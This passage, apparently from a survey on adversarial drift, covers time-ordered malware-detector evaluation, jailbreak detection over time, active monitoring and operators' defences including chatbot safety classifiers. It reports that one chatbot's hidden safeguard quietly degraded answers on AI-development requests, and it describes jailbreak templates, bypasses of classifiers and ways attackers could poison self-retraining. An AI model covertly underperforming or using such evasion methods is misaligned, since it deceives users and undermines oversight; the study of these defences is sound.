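In the contests described so far, the experimenters programmed the attackers or chose the methods the attackers could learn. Dated collections of malware and chatbot prompts come from real attackers with their own aims and budgets. Researchers can use these collections to measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date and whether retraining keeps up. The collections are weaker evidence about why the data changed, because most of these attackers never encountered the classifier that researchers later tested.

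### Testing in time order

Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation, in which they shuffle a dataset, train on most of it, test on the rest, and repeat with other splits. Many training files are then newer than some of the test files, so the classifier learns from data that was not yet available when those test files first appeared.

This inflates accuracy because malware comes in families, groups of programs that share much of their code. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of the malware from families in its training data and 40% of the rest. In a shuffled year of data, nearly every family has members in the training set, so the classifier detects about 95%. If researchers instead train on January to June and test on July to December, and half the later malware belongs to new families, it detects 67.5%. New families are common enough for this to matter. In the 2024 Windows malware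 used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, between 27% and 50% of each month's families were absent from the previous month's data.

*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of a 2019 paper by Pendlebury and colleagues, treats such mistakes as a source of bias in malware research. Its first rule is that every training file must be older than every test file. The malware and the harmless software in a test must also come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier could distinguish old malware from new apps by the version of Android they were written for, without learning anything about malware. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, which is around 10% for Android apps.

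A single score can also hide when the decline happens, so Pendlebury and colleagues measure the area under time, or AUT. For monthly scores f_1 to f_N, it averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results:

AUT = [ (f_1 + f_2)/2 + (f_2 + f_3)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

A classifier that scores 80, 40, 20 and 20 over four months has an AUT of 36.7. One that scores 50 every month has an AUT of 50, although it would rank lower in a test that covered only the first month.

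### What falling accuracy leaves open

Time-ordered tests show that a classifier gets worse over time, but many causes of the decline have nothing to do with evasion. For Android, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* lists causes such as changes to the system's programming interfaces, new habits among app developers, and malware families that appear or die out. A criminal group may rewrite its malware just to steal from a different banking app.

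A classifier's F-measure can fall even when malware and harmless apps look the same as before. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. If 10% of apps are malware, its F-measure is 0.90. If the share of malware drops to 2%, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags, and the F-measure falls to 0.75.

Results also depend on how researchers label apps. They usually count an app as malware if a minimum number of antivirus engines flag it on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines. In *REPLICANT*, raising the minimum from two engines to four lowered the misclassification rate for 2022 malware from 63.8% to 46.9%. A malicious app that evades all the engines enters the dataset as harmless unless they start detecting it before researchers collect the labels, so the attacks that matter most for adversarial drift are especially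 likely to be mislabelled.

The largest problem is that attackers respond to the products they face. A malware author in 2023 had reason to study the checks on Google's app store and the leading antivirus programs, but not a classifier that existed only in a laboratory. If the laboratory classifier does badly on malware from 2023, the malware's authors may have been evading other detectors that use similar features, or they may not have been evading anything. Malware authors also tend to improve and disguise their programs at the same time, as *REPLICANT* acknowledges, so one new version can contain both kinds of change.

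Better evidence would come from comparing attackers who faced different classifiers. If malware aimed at one classifier drops a feature within days of that classifier starting to rely on it, while malware aimed at another keeps the feature, the attackers were probably responding to the classifier. Without the comparison, researchers couldn't rule out that the feature was going out of use everywhere. A mail provider could run such a test by randomly assigning accounts to one of two filters, although spammers who tested their messages on both would make the difference harder to detect. Public archives seldom record which classifier each sample had to get past, and none of the studies below makes this comparison.

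A classifier's accuracy can stay steady during adversarial drift. A provider that repairs its filter every day may block nearly all spam even if spammers also rewrite their messages every day.

### A separate classifier for each malware family

Kantchelian and colleagues, who supplied the idea of data nullification, were already testing in time order in 2013. They used a collection of dated malware files, which, according to Baqazi's slides, they split at mid-April into two periods of 60,000 files each. They trained support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side, and kept false alarms below 1%. They concluded that researchers should respect the order in which files appear and avoid random cross-validation. A second experiment, with the newest files as the test set, led them to the same conclusion.

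The proposed design trains a separate classifier for each malware family and combines the results. There are two ways to train these classifiers. In the one-versus-all method, the classifier for family A learns to separate A from everything else, including family B. In the one-versus-good method, it learns to separate A only from legitimate files, so new or mislabelled examples of B can't change it. With this second method, an attacker who corrupts the data on one family, or floods the system with one campaign, does limited damage to the detection of other families.

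With this design, false alarms add up if a file counts as malware whenever any family's classifier flags it. Fifty classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.02% of legitimate files could together flag up to 1%. A new family also has no classifier until somebody recognises it as a family and collects examples.

Kantchelian and colleagues argue that operators should do more than choose features and label examples, and that the system should help them understand its decisions. An analyst can check a decision such as "this file belongs to family A" and, if it is wrong, knows which training set to correct.

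If an analyst labels a file from a large campaign as malware, the retrained classifier should at least get that file right. Ordinary training deliberately doesn't guarantee this, because some labels are wrong and a classifier that fits every training example exactly often does poorly on new ones. The proposed solution is to add a blacklist and a whitelist around the classifier, so that known important files always get the correct answer. A list of exact files will stop a campaign that sends identical copies, but attackers can evade it by changing a single byte, and detection then depends on the classifier again.

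### Android detectors followed for three years

*REPLICANT* (2026) applies TESSERACT's rules to 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained seven kinds of detector on one year of apps and tested them on later ones. They did this for two different training years and averaged the results, because a single period can be unusually easy or hard.

Without updates, the detectors had an average F-measure of 80.4 in the first month after training, on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 26.7 over the full three years. The table extends the earlier comparison of active learning and adversarial training to detectors that were never updated and to attackers who see only a detector's decisions. As before, the attacking program inserts code from harmless apps into malware.

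| Detector | F-measure over time | Attack success with full access | Attack success seeing only decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new evasive samples each month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

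For active learning, the researchers labeled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about each month, out of an average of about 4,700. This recovered less than half of the 54-point drop from the first month's score to the three-year score.

Handling ordinary drift and resisting evasion proved largely separate because each kind of training uses different examples. Active learning adds new apps and new malware families but no malware padded with harmless code, while adversarial training adds many padded samples, all made from old malware. Training the detector on evasive samples first and on ordinary new apps afterwards reduced its resistance to evasion. The method in the last row of the table avoids this by attacking the newly collected malware every month and adding the successful attacks to the training data.

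Most of the drift in the real malware probably didn't resemble the simulated attack. If malware writers had often padded their programs with harmless code in the same way, the monthly labels would have included examples, and active learning should have done more than lower the attack's success from 99.9% to 98.2%. Adversarial training should likewise have improved detection of later malware by more than 2.8 points. Malware writers could still have hidden malicious code from detectors in other ways, such as downloading it after installation.

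Adversarial training lowered the average F-measure in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8, so an operator who looked only at that month would have rejected it. The difference between short-term and long-term results was sharpest for SecSVM, a linear detector designed to resist evasion. Adversarial training cut its first-month score from 78.7 to 60.8 but raised its three-year score from 24.7 to 32.2, apparently because training on the altered malware helped it recognise later variants. But three of the seven detectors also had lower scores over three years, and the long-term gain matters mainly to an operator who never updates the detector. When detectors were updated through active learning, the adversarially trained ones did slightly worse on ordinary apps than the others.

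The low attack success rates in the table apply only to an attacking program that learned its method at the start and never changed it. In a separate test, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the code fragments that an attacker could insert. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose as it received more fragments, reaching 91.3% with the full set. How long a hardened detector stays safe therefore depends on how quickly attackers find new material, which the three-year test held fixed.

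### Old detectors are easier to evade

Ordinary drift makes evasion easier, although the two need different remedies. In *REPLICANT*'s tests, 70.0% of attacks succeeded with malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% with malware one year newer, 89.4% with malware two years newer and 95.4% with malware three years newer. These tests used only malware that every detector caught before the attack. Old detectors apparently recognised new malware with less confidence, so fewer changes were enough to reverse the classification.

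*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* looks at a longer period, with Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It describes each app in two ways. The 166 static features record what the app declares about itself, such as the permissions it requests, and the 288 dynamic features count the calls it makes to the operating system while running. The researchers ran one set of apps on real phones and another on emulators. They trained seven kinds of classifier, including random forests and neural networks, and compared three arrangements:

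- Training and testing on apps from the same year, which gives a baseline without drift.
- Training on one year and testing on later years without updates.
- Retraining every year on all the data collected so far, then testing on later apps.

As the time between training and testing grew, accuracy fell on both ordinary apps and apps the researchers had altered. Attack success rates rose for some combinations of attack and features, especially those that used static features or a simple attack that followed a substitute model's gradient. Retraining on all past data reduced the loss of robustness but didn't eliminate it.

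The study separates drift, which came from the history of Android, from attacks, which the researchers added themselves. These attacks changed lists of features, with limits on how many could change and by how much, but didn't produce working apps. The study therefore supports the claim that drift leaves a detector more exposed, but it doesn't measure how often anyone exploited this.

### Windows detectors updated every month

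*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* starts with a detector that already adapts to drift. The detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The researchers trained it on malware from March to May 2024. From July onwards, they updated it each month with 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. The last of the five tests used malware from December.

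The detector was tested against two attacks. The first, PGD, requires full access to the network and slightly changes every pixel of the image. The second, MalGuise, changes the program itself by redirecting calls through added code that does nothing, so the program still works. It needs only the detector's score for each version. PGD got past the undefended detector every time, while MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time on average.

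The difference has two plausible explanations. PGD alters the image directly, and the result may not correspond to any working program, so its perfect success rate overstates the practical danger. MalGuise produces real programs, but its changes affect only small parts of the image, and the researchers suggest that these parts have little effect on the network's output. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a detector that reads the file's bytes directly, so the image-based detector's design seems to have protected it by accident.

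The defences train the detector on malware altered by attacks. The table shows the most relevant defences. "Detected" is the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught while flagging between 0.5% and 2% of harmless files.

| Training | Detected | Success of stronger PGD | Success of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Weaker PGD, old and new files | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
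| Stronger PGD, old and new files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

Each defence worked mainly against the attack it had trained on. Training on the weaker form of PGD cut that attack's success rate to 3.2%, but attackers who made changes four times as large still succeeded about three quarters of the time. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD had no clear effect on MalGuise's success rate, which varied too much from month to month for the difference between 12.9% and 10.2% to mean much.

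Defending against PGD required attacking the older files as well as the new ones. When the researchers attacked only the new files, the weaker form of PGD still succeeded 28.6% of the time. Against MalGuise, attacking the older files too lowered attack success by only two more points, and it reduced the share of ordinary malware the detector caught from 70% to 31%. Each monthly update also took more than 18 hours, compared with 15 minutes without any defence. The researchers think that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the detector learns little about new malware from examples made from old malware.

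For an operator who updates monthly, the quickest useful defence was to run MalGuise on the latest malware and retrain, which took about 45 minutes per update. But the best choice of defence depends on the next attack, which the operator has to guess. The researchers propose running several detectors, each trained against a different attack, and flagging a file if any of them does. They haven't tested this, and it could raise more false alarms.

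The study's harmless files had no dates, so the researchers assumed that harmless software didn't change. This breaks the rule that both classes should come from the same period, so the monthly tests measure drift in malware alone. To compare all nine versions of the detector fairly, the researchers also attacked only malware that every version caught, which left as few as 54 files for one month.

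### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

Chatbot providers face a similar problem with jailbreak prompts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. It studies universal jailbreaks, which are reusable templates with a space for any harmful request. A typical one tells the chatbot to act as a version of itself in "developer mode".

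Real attackers wrote the jailbreak templates, but the timing is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use only 76 templates from a website where people voted for the ones that worked, so each template appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks at random. They based half of the draws, on average, on a template's total votes, to represent novices who pick popular templates, and the other half on how fast its votes were rising, to represent experienced users who follow trends. The remaining 900 jailbreaks came from dated posts on online forums and similar sites, and the benign prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot.

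A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Some of this drift may have been adversarial, because providers were training their chatbots to refuse known jailbreaks and users had to find new ones. But the users weren't responding to the detector, which didn't exist when they wrote the jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's prompts itself, and retrained it with those prompts added to the training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as when they retrained it on correct human labels. The self-labeling method used human labels only from the first month.

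This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose a jailbreak contains ten stock phrases, and the detector flags any prompt containing at least five phrases it recognises. If jailbreak writers replace two phrases a week, the detector still recognises eight, labels the prompt a jailbreak, and learns the two new phrases in that week's retraining. After five weeks, all ten phrases are new and the detector has missed no jailbreaks. But if the writers replace six phrases at once, the detector recognises only four and labels the prompts benign. After retraining on those labels, it treats the six new phrases as signs of a harmless prompt. The same problem occurs if writers replace two phrases a week but the detector is retrained only once a month, because by the third week it recognises only four.

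The experiments show this dependence on good initial labels and frequent updates. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
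| One week | every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With only one week of human labels at the start, self-labelling helped less, and the benefit disappeared when retraining was infrequent. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector with one week of labels did worse with weekly self-labelling (97.5%) than without any retraining (98.0%). Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the prompts to save computing time also removed the benefit. A detector's own labels are least reliable on those prompts, and easy examples seem necessary to outweigh the mistakes.

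The dataset probably makes self-labelling look safer than it would be for a provider, because about one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would label about 3,890 true jailbreaks and 20 benign prompts as jailbreaks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then out of a million prompts it would label 997 true jailbreaks and 999 benign prompts as jailbreaks, so half of its new jailbreak examples would be wrong.

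All the jailbreaks also contain a harmful request, while most of the benign prompts don't. The detector may have learned partly to recognise harmful requests, which would help it label a jailbreak with a new template correctly even if it couldn't recognise the template. Piet and colleagues gave each jailbreak a different request to stop the detector from memorising common ones, but this doesn't remove the difference between the jailbreaks and most benign prompts.

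### Testing what a prompt does

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. It begins only when a moderation tool flags the chatbot's answer as harmful. A language model then separates the suspected template from the request inside it. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the template and sends the resulting prompts to a chatbot. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak.

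On the full dataset, active monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and falsely flagged 1% of benign prompts. The self-trained detector was more accurate on these familiar jailbreaks, but active monitoring caught more of two kinds of automatically generated attack that the training data didn't contain. Of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% and the self-trained detector 10%. For GCG, which adds strings of seemingly random characters to a request, the figures were 79% and 14%.

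The two methods also missed different jailbreaks in the original data. About 57% of the prompts that the self-trained detector missed had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring could detect three quarters of those. Results from active monitoring could be used as new training examples for the faster detector, but an analyst would have to check them first. In a service with a million benign prompts a day, a 1% false alarm rate would mislabel 10,000 of them as jailbreaks, and adding them all to the training data would quickly corrupt it.

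Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design their prompts to get past it, so their results apply to a detector keeping up with prompts that change for other reasons. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could save up changes and release them all at once, causing the detector to mislabel the new prompts. An attacker who could submit enough prompts might also gradually corrupt the training data. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of the main dataset because they considered such attacks rarer and more expensive than handwritten ones in 2023. In Tava's 2026 experiment, a language model wrote new attacks without human help, so sudden changes may now take less effort.

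Active monitoring flags templates that work for many kinds of harm, whatever their wording. Piet and colleagues found that it missed some jailbreaks written for one particular request. An attacker who wanted only one dangerous answer could try to evade it by writing a new prompt for that request. This would take more work than copying a popular template, and the prompt wouldn't help people who wanted something else.

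## What operators of deployed classifiers report

Companies that run a classifier can watch attackers respond to it. The people who wrote the jailbreaks in the ten-month dataset, by contrast, had never faced the detector that researchers later tested on those jailbreaks. Company reports describe methods in detail but give few results, because companies choose what to publish and attackers can read it too.

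### Four phases of an attack

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook defended itself against spam, fake accounts and phishing. In March 2011 the system checked about 25 billion user actions a day. The paper divides the cycle of attack and defence into four phases.

| Phase | Situation | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and Facebook hasn't detected it | Shorten it, with user reports and searches for unusual patterns |
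| Detect | Facebook knows about the attack but is still building a response | Shorten it, by building and deploying new features and models faster |
| Defense | The response works and the attackers haven't noticed | Lengthen it, by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attackers have noticed and are looking for a way around | Lengthen it, by using features that are expensive to change |

In the earlier formula for a filter's share of protected days, the first two phases make up the repair time F, and the last two the resistance time R. The formula understates the value of speed on a social network, where attacks spread. In one phishing campaign, attackers used a few accounts to send links to a fake login page, then sent more links from the accounts of people who fell for it. Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour. If such a campaign doubled in size every hour, detecting it one hour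 earlier would prevent about half of the messages sent before detection.

Like the email spammers Fawcett described, phishers on Facebook disguised their text once filters caught it. They also spread their messages over more of the site's channels. Facebook responded with features based on spam reports, signs of disguise, and senders' IP addresses. The address features worked well because attackers could only get around them by sending through proxies and networks of hijacked computers. These features ended that attack and lengthened the Mutate phase, but the cycle continued when attackers later used the same networks to log in to stolen accounts.

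### Speed before accuracy

Stein and colleagues would rather have a classifier with a 2% false alarm rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They point out that attacks also change while engineers refine a model, which makes the training data less relevant. Perfecting the response to one attack also delays the response to others.

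Facebook originally had to change its program code and send it to thousands of machines whenever a classifier needed a new feature. Its engineers therefore designed a small programming language for defining features, and they could load new definitions without restarting anything. Some features, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds, which shortens the Attack phase. Others took 5 to 10 seconds, and features that combined a whole day's data took up to a day. Stein and colleagues argue that the slower features are harder for attackers to adapt to because they draw on more data, so they lengthen the Mutate phase.

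Acting this quickly leaves little time to check for mistakes. According to the broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw the system, which could act without their approval.

Google's advertising business was less willing to accept errors. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes blocking an honest advertiser and showing a harmful advertisement as extremely serious errors. Google's models blocked or allowed an ad automatically only when their confidence was high, and trained experts reviewed some of the uncertain cases. Google had tried cheaper labelling by large groups of non-experts, but the labels weren't good enough.

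When the experts discovered a new kind of attack, they could also write a rule by hand and put it into use within minutes. The precision of these rules surprised Sculley and colleagues. The rules couldn't adapt, so Google monitored each one and removed it when it stopped working. The rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's effect, but they protected users while the engineers trained a model. Training could also be quick, because active learning often needed only a few dozen labelled examples.

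Neither company tried to calculate attackers' best responses in advance. Sculley and colleagues cite the game model of Dalvi and colleagues but consider it hard to model real attackers accurately. They expect human review to make probing less useful, though they don't test this. In their measurements, a new training method raised recall, the share of bad ads that the models caught, by up to 15% at the strict threshold for automatic blocking. A better way of choosing ads for review increased the experts' effective impact by 50%.

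### Hiding a block or delaying it

Attackers have no reason to change a method that still seems to work. When Facebook suspected an account of phishing, it could hide the account's messages from everyone but the account itself. This stopped the harm immediately and kept the attacker from noticing right away.

Delaying the block itself lets more of the attack through. If phishers are sending 10,000 messages an hour, a day's wait lets through 240,000. In the theory of patient attackers, waiting before using feedback does give attackers less reason to mislead the defender. Stein and colleagues mention that some of Facebook's responses could run later or in batches, but they don't recommend waiting during an attack. They try to respond quickly while making it take longer for attackers to discover the response.

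A hidden block probably works for only a limited time, because an attacker can check from a second account whether messages arrive, or notice that nobody is entering passwords any more. Stein and colleagues mention subverting "attack canaries", presumably the accounts attackers watch to detect blocks, but they don't report how long attackers remained fooled.

Silently blocking messages harms innocent users. If Facebook wrongly suspected someone, they would keep writing to friends who never received the messages. Without an error notice, they would have no reason to appeal, and Facebook would not receive the complaint that might have revealed its mistake.

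### Acting against accounts

A spammer can rewrite a blocked message in seconds, but replacing a blocked account takes more work. Facebook responded to abuse by returning stolen accounts to their owners, deleting fake ones, and trying to educate real users who annoyed others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers.

Deleting fake accounts early makes them less profitable. Suppose a fake account costs $1 to set up and earns 20 cents a day. It is worth creating if it survives for a week, but not if Facebook deletes it within four days. Stolen accounts are worth more because their owners' friends trust them, so attackers use them more carefully.

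Sullivan's (2017) slides on Facebook's defences list other ways to hinder or deter attackers. Facebook could limit how often an account acted, block logins until the user had removed malware, or ask the user to identify friends in photographs. It could also take serious offenders to court or report them to the police. These measures also inconvenience legitimate users, and they don't always stop attackers. Stein and colleagues found that one family of malware tricked the owners of infected computers into solving CAPTCHAs for it, with success rates similar to those of ordinary users.

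According to ClickZ's *Google Removed 134 Million 'Bad' Ads in 2011*, Google suspended 248,000 advertisers in 2010 and 824,000 in 2011, while the number of ads it refused rose from 56.7 million to 134 million. These counts can't show whether users were safer, because they would rise if Google caught a larger share of bad ads or if advertisers submitted more of them. The number of bad ads that still reached users is more informative. In ClickZ's *Google Removing More 'Bad Ads' From Platforms*, Google claims, by its own estimate, to have halved that number in 2011 and gives faster responses as one reason.

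### Classifiers trained from written rules

Chatbot providers have to stop people from extracting dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence developed by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and stops it if it becomes harmful.

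To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. A language model then produces examples of both. Anthropic also translates and rephrases the examples or combines them with known jailbreak techniques. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain, without waiting to collect many real attacks.

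The published results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic offered money to break. In an estimated 4,720 hours of testing, no participant submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants learned which of their submitted answers had passed, which is more feedback than most real attackers would get. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a practical chatbot.

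The second system used improved training and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot's own safety training. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations than the chatbot did without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. The stricter prototype had resisted human testers, but Sharma and colleagues tested this more usable system only with automated attacks.

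### What changed in the next generation

After further testing revealed weaknesses, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the system. The first, like the 2025 systems, classified prompts and answers separately, so attackers could evade both classifiers by splitting a harmful exchange between the prompt and the answer. The second classified the answer together with the prompt, which made attacks harder but required 50% more computation.

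The third version reduced computation by using a small classifier to screen every exchange and sending about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier could raise many false alarms, because an alarm led only to a second check. The fourth version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activations. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

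In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight test questions, got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
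| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system, which is a large and clear reduction. It says refusals of harmless queries also fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table lists 0.073% for the version with separate classifiers, so the rate fell by only about a third from that version to the final one. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came from something other than the new design, or from measuring refusals differently. The final version also refused more traffic than the two before it.

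The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version had been as easy to break as the first version in the table, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it had been as easy to break as the third version, the chance would have been 48%. These figures assume that every query was equally likely to succeed, although the test questions and testers' rewards also changed between versions.

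Combining a probe with a classifier still has a plausible advantage. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, and together the probe and classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The hidden model in Predict-Detect was useful for the same reason.

A disguise that gets past a classifier can still leave the attacker with less accurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They see this difference as a warning that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

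OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks whether a conversation is about a high-risk subject such as biology, instead of looking for jailbreaks. It therefore sends many harmless biology questions to the second stage. Sending them there uses computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

### Starting strict and loosening later

Anthropic's later reports concern Claude Fable 5, a model it released on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Researchers at Amazon soon got the model to identify software weaknesses, which the classifiers should have prevented. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities.

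Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The model returned on July 1, so the repair took less than three weeks, including the talks with the government. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the increase. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon already reported, which is how a myopic defender would measure success. It doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to find a variation that gets through.

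Anthropic argues that the bypass did little harm, because several weaker models could find the same weaknesses. It attributes the limited harm partly to a "safety margin", meaning the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary therefore gains only low-risk help. The margin can give the defender time for a repair, but legitimate users lose that help even when nobody is attacking.

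Anthropic began even more cautiously with biology, blocking almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so users still get an answer.

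This reverses the usual cycle, in which a defender starts with a loose filter and tightens it after an attack. Attackers have less opportunity early on, but more legitimate requests are blocked until the operator learns which ones are safe. Anthropic checked that the looser classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content but doesn't report how often it did, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more attacks through.

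Knowing who is making a request can reduce these errors. Anthropic says that security professionals and attackers often make the same requests, and differ in whether they are authorised. It plans to block the riskier requests for everyone until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. Verified access would help legitimate specialists, but it would also give attackers more reason to steal their accounts.

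### A hidden safeguard that users rejected

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice. It made the model less effective when a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. After protests, Anthropic agreed within two days of the release to make the safeguard visible.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release it quickly with few false positives. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff. It told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

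This account is unusually direct about the drawback of visible feedback, which lets attackers probe the classifier's boundary and may force the operator to block more harmless requests around it. The hidden version also harmed users, because a researcher could rely on a worse answer without knowing that the system had weakened it. A paying customer with a legitimate question has a stronger claim to an explanation than a phisher whose messages disappear.

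### The price of each method

| Method | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Faster updates | Google's hand-written rules | Less time to find false alarms, and rules that soon go out of date |
| Less informative feedback | Facebook's hidden blocks | Wrongly blocked users get no explanation |
| Delayed enforcement | Letting a known attack run so that attackers learn less | Users remain exposed until the block |
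| Action against accounts | Google's suspensions of advertisers | One mistake can shut out an honest business |
| Higher costs for attackers | Facebook's use of IP addresses | Innocent people who travel or share a connection can look suspicious |

A fast, visible block limits the damage, but attackers learn sooner that they need a new method. Suspending an account also alerts them, although they lose the account. Operators with limited staff must decide which attacks to respond to fastest. For jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes a severity score based on how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and find.

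None of these operators reports a test that compares hidden and visible blocks on similar attackers. They prefer one method based on experience, which may be sound, but the size of each effect remains unknown.

### Successful attacks that leave no record

Operators can count the attacks they block, but not those that succeed unnoticed. Google partly solved this problem by having experts also review some of the ads that its models had classified as safe. If experts check 1,000 out of a million such ads and find two harmful ones, the million probably include about 2,000 harmful ads. Sculley and colleagues could therefore estimate how many harmful ads the models missed, as long as the experts recognised them. However, they rescaled the precision and recall figures in their published graphs to protect sensitive data.

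Facebook's system let engineers test a defence by applying it to most of the affected users and withholding it from a small group. If the classifier labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, for example, engineers could check how often people in the small group rejected those requests. That group remained exposed during the test. Stein and colleagues describe this method but publish no results from it. They believe the system helped make Facebook "the safest place on the Internet", but they give no measurement to support this.

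Chatbot providers face the same uncertainty. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's claimed jailbreaks of Fable 5 and found that they gave an attacker no meaningful help. In a wider review of recent use, the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Such a review can miss the best-disguised attacks, because they look like ordinary use to reviewers as well as to the classifier. Paid testing can also miss attacks. Experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version of its classifiers, though no participant in the programme had found one.

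Even a perfect count of successful attacks wouldn't show how much drift the classifier had caused. Facebook's two groups of users faced the same attackers, who had already adapted to the defence protecting most of the site. Anthropic measured the final version's refusal rate in a "shadow deployment", in which a classifier runs alongside the live service without affecting it. Users didn't see the new classifier's decisions, so that month of traffic couldn't show how they would change their prompts once it began to block them.
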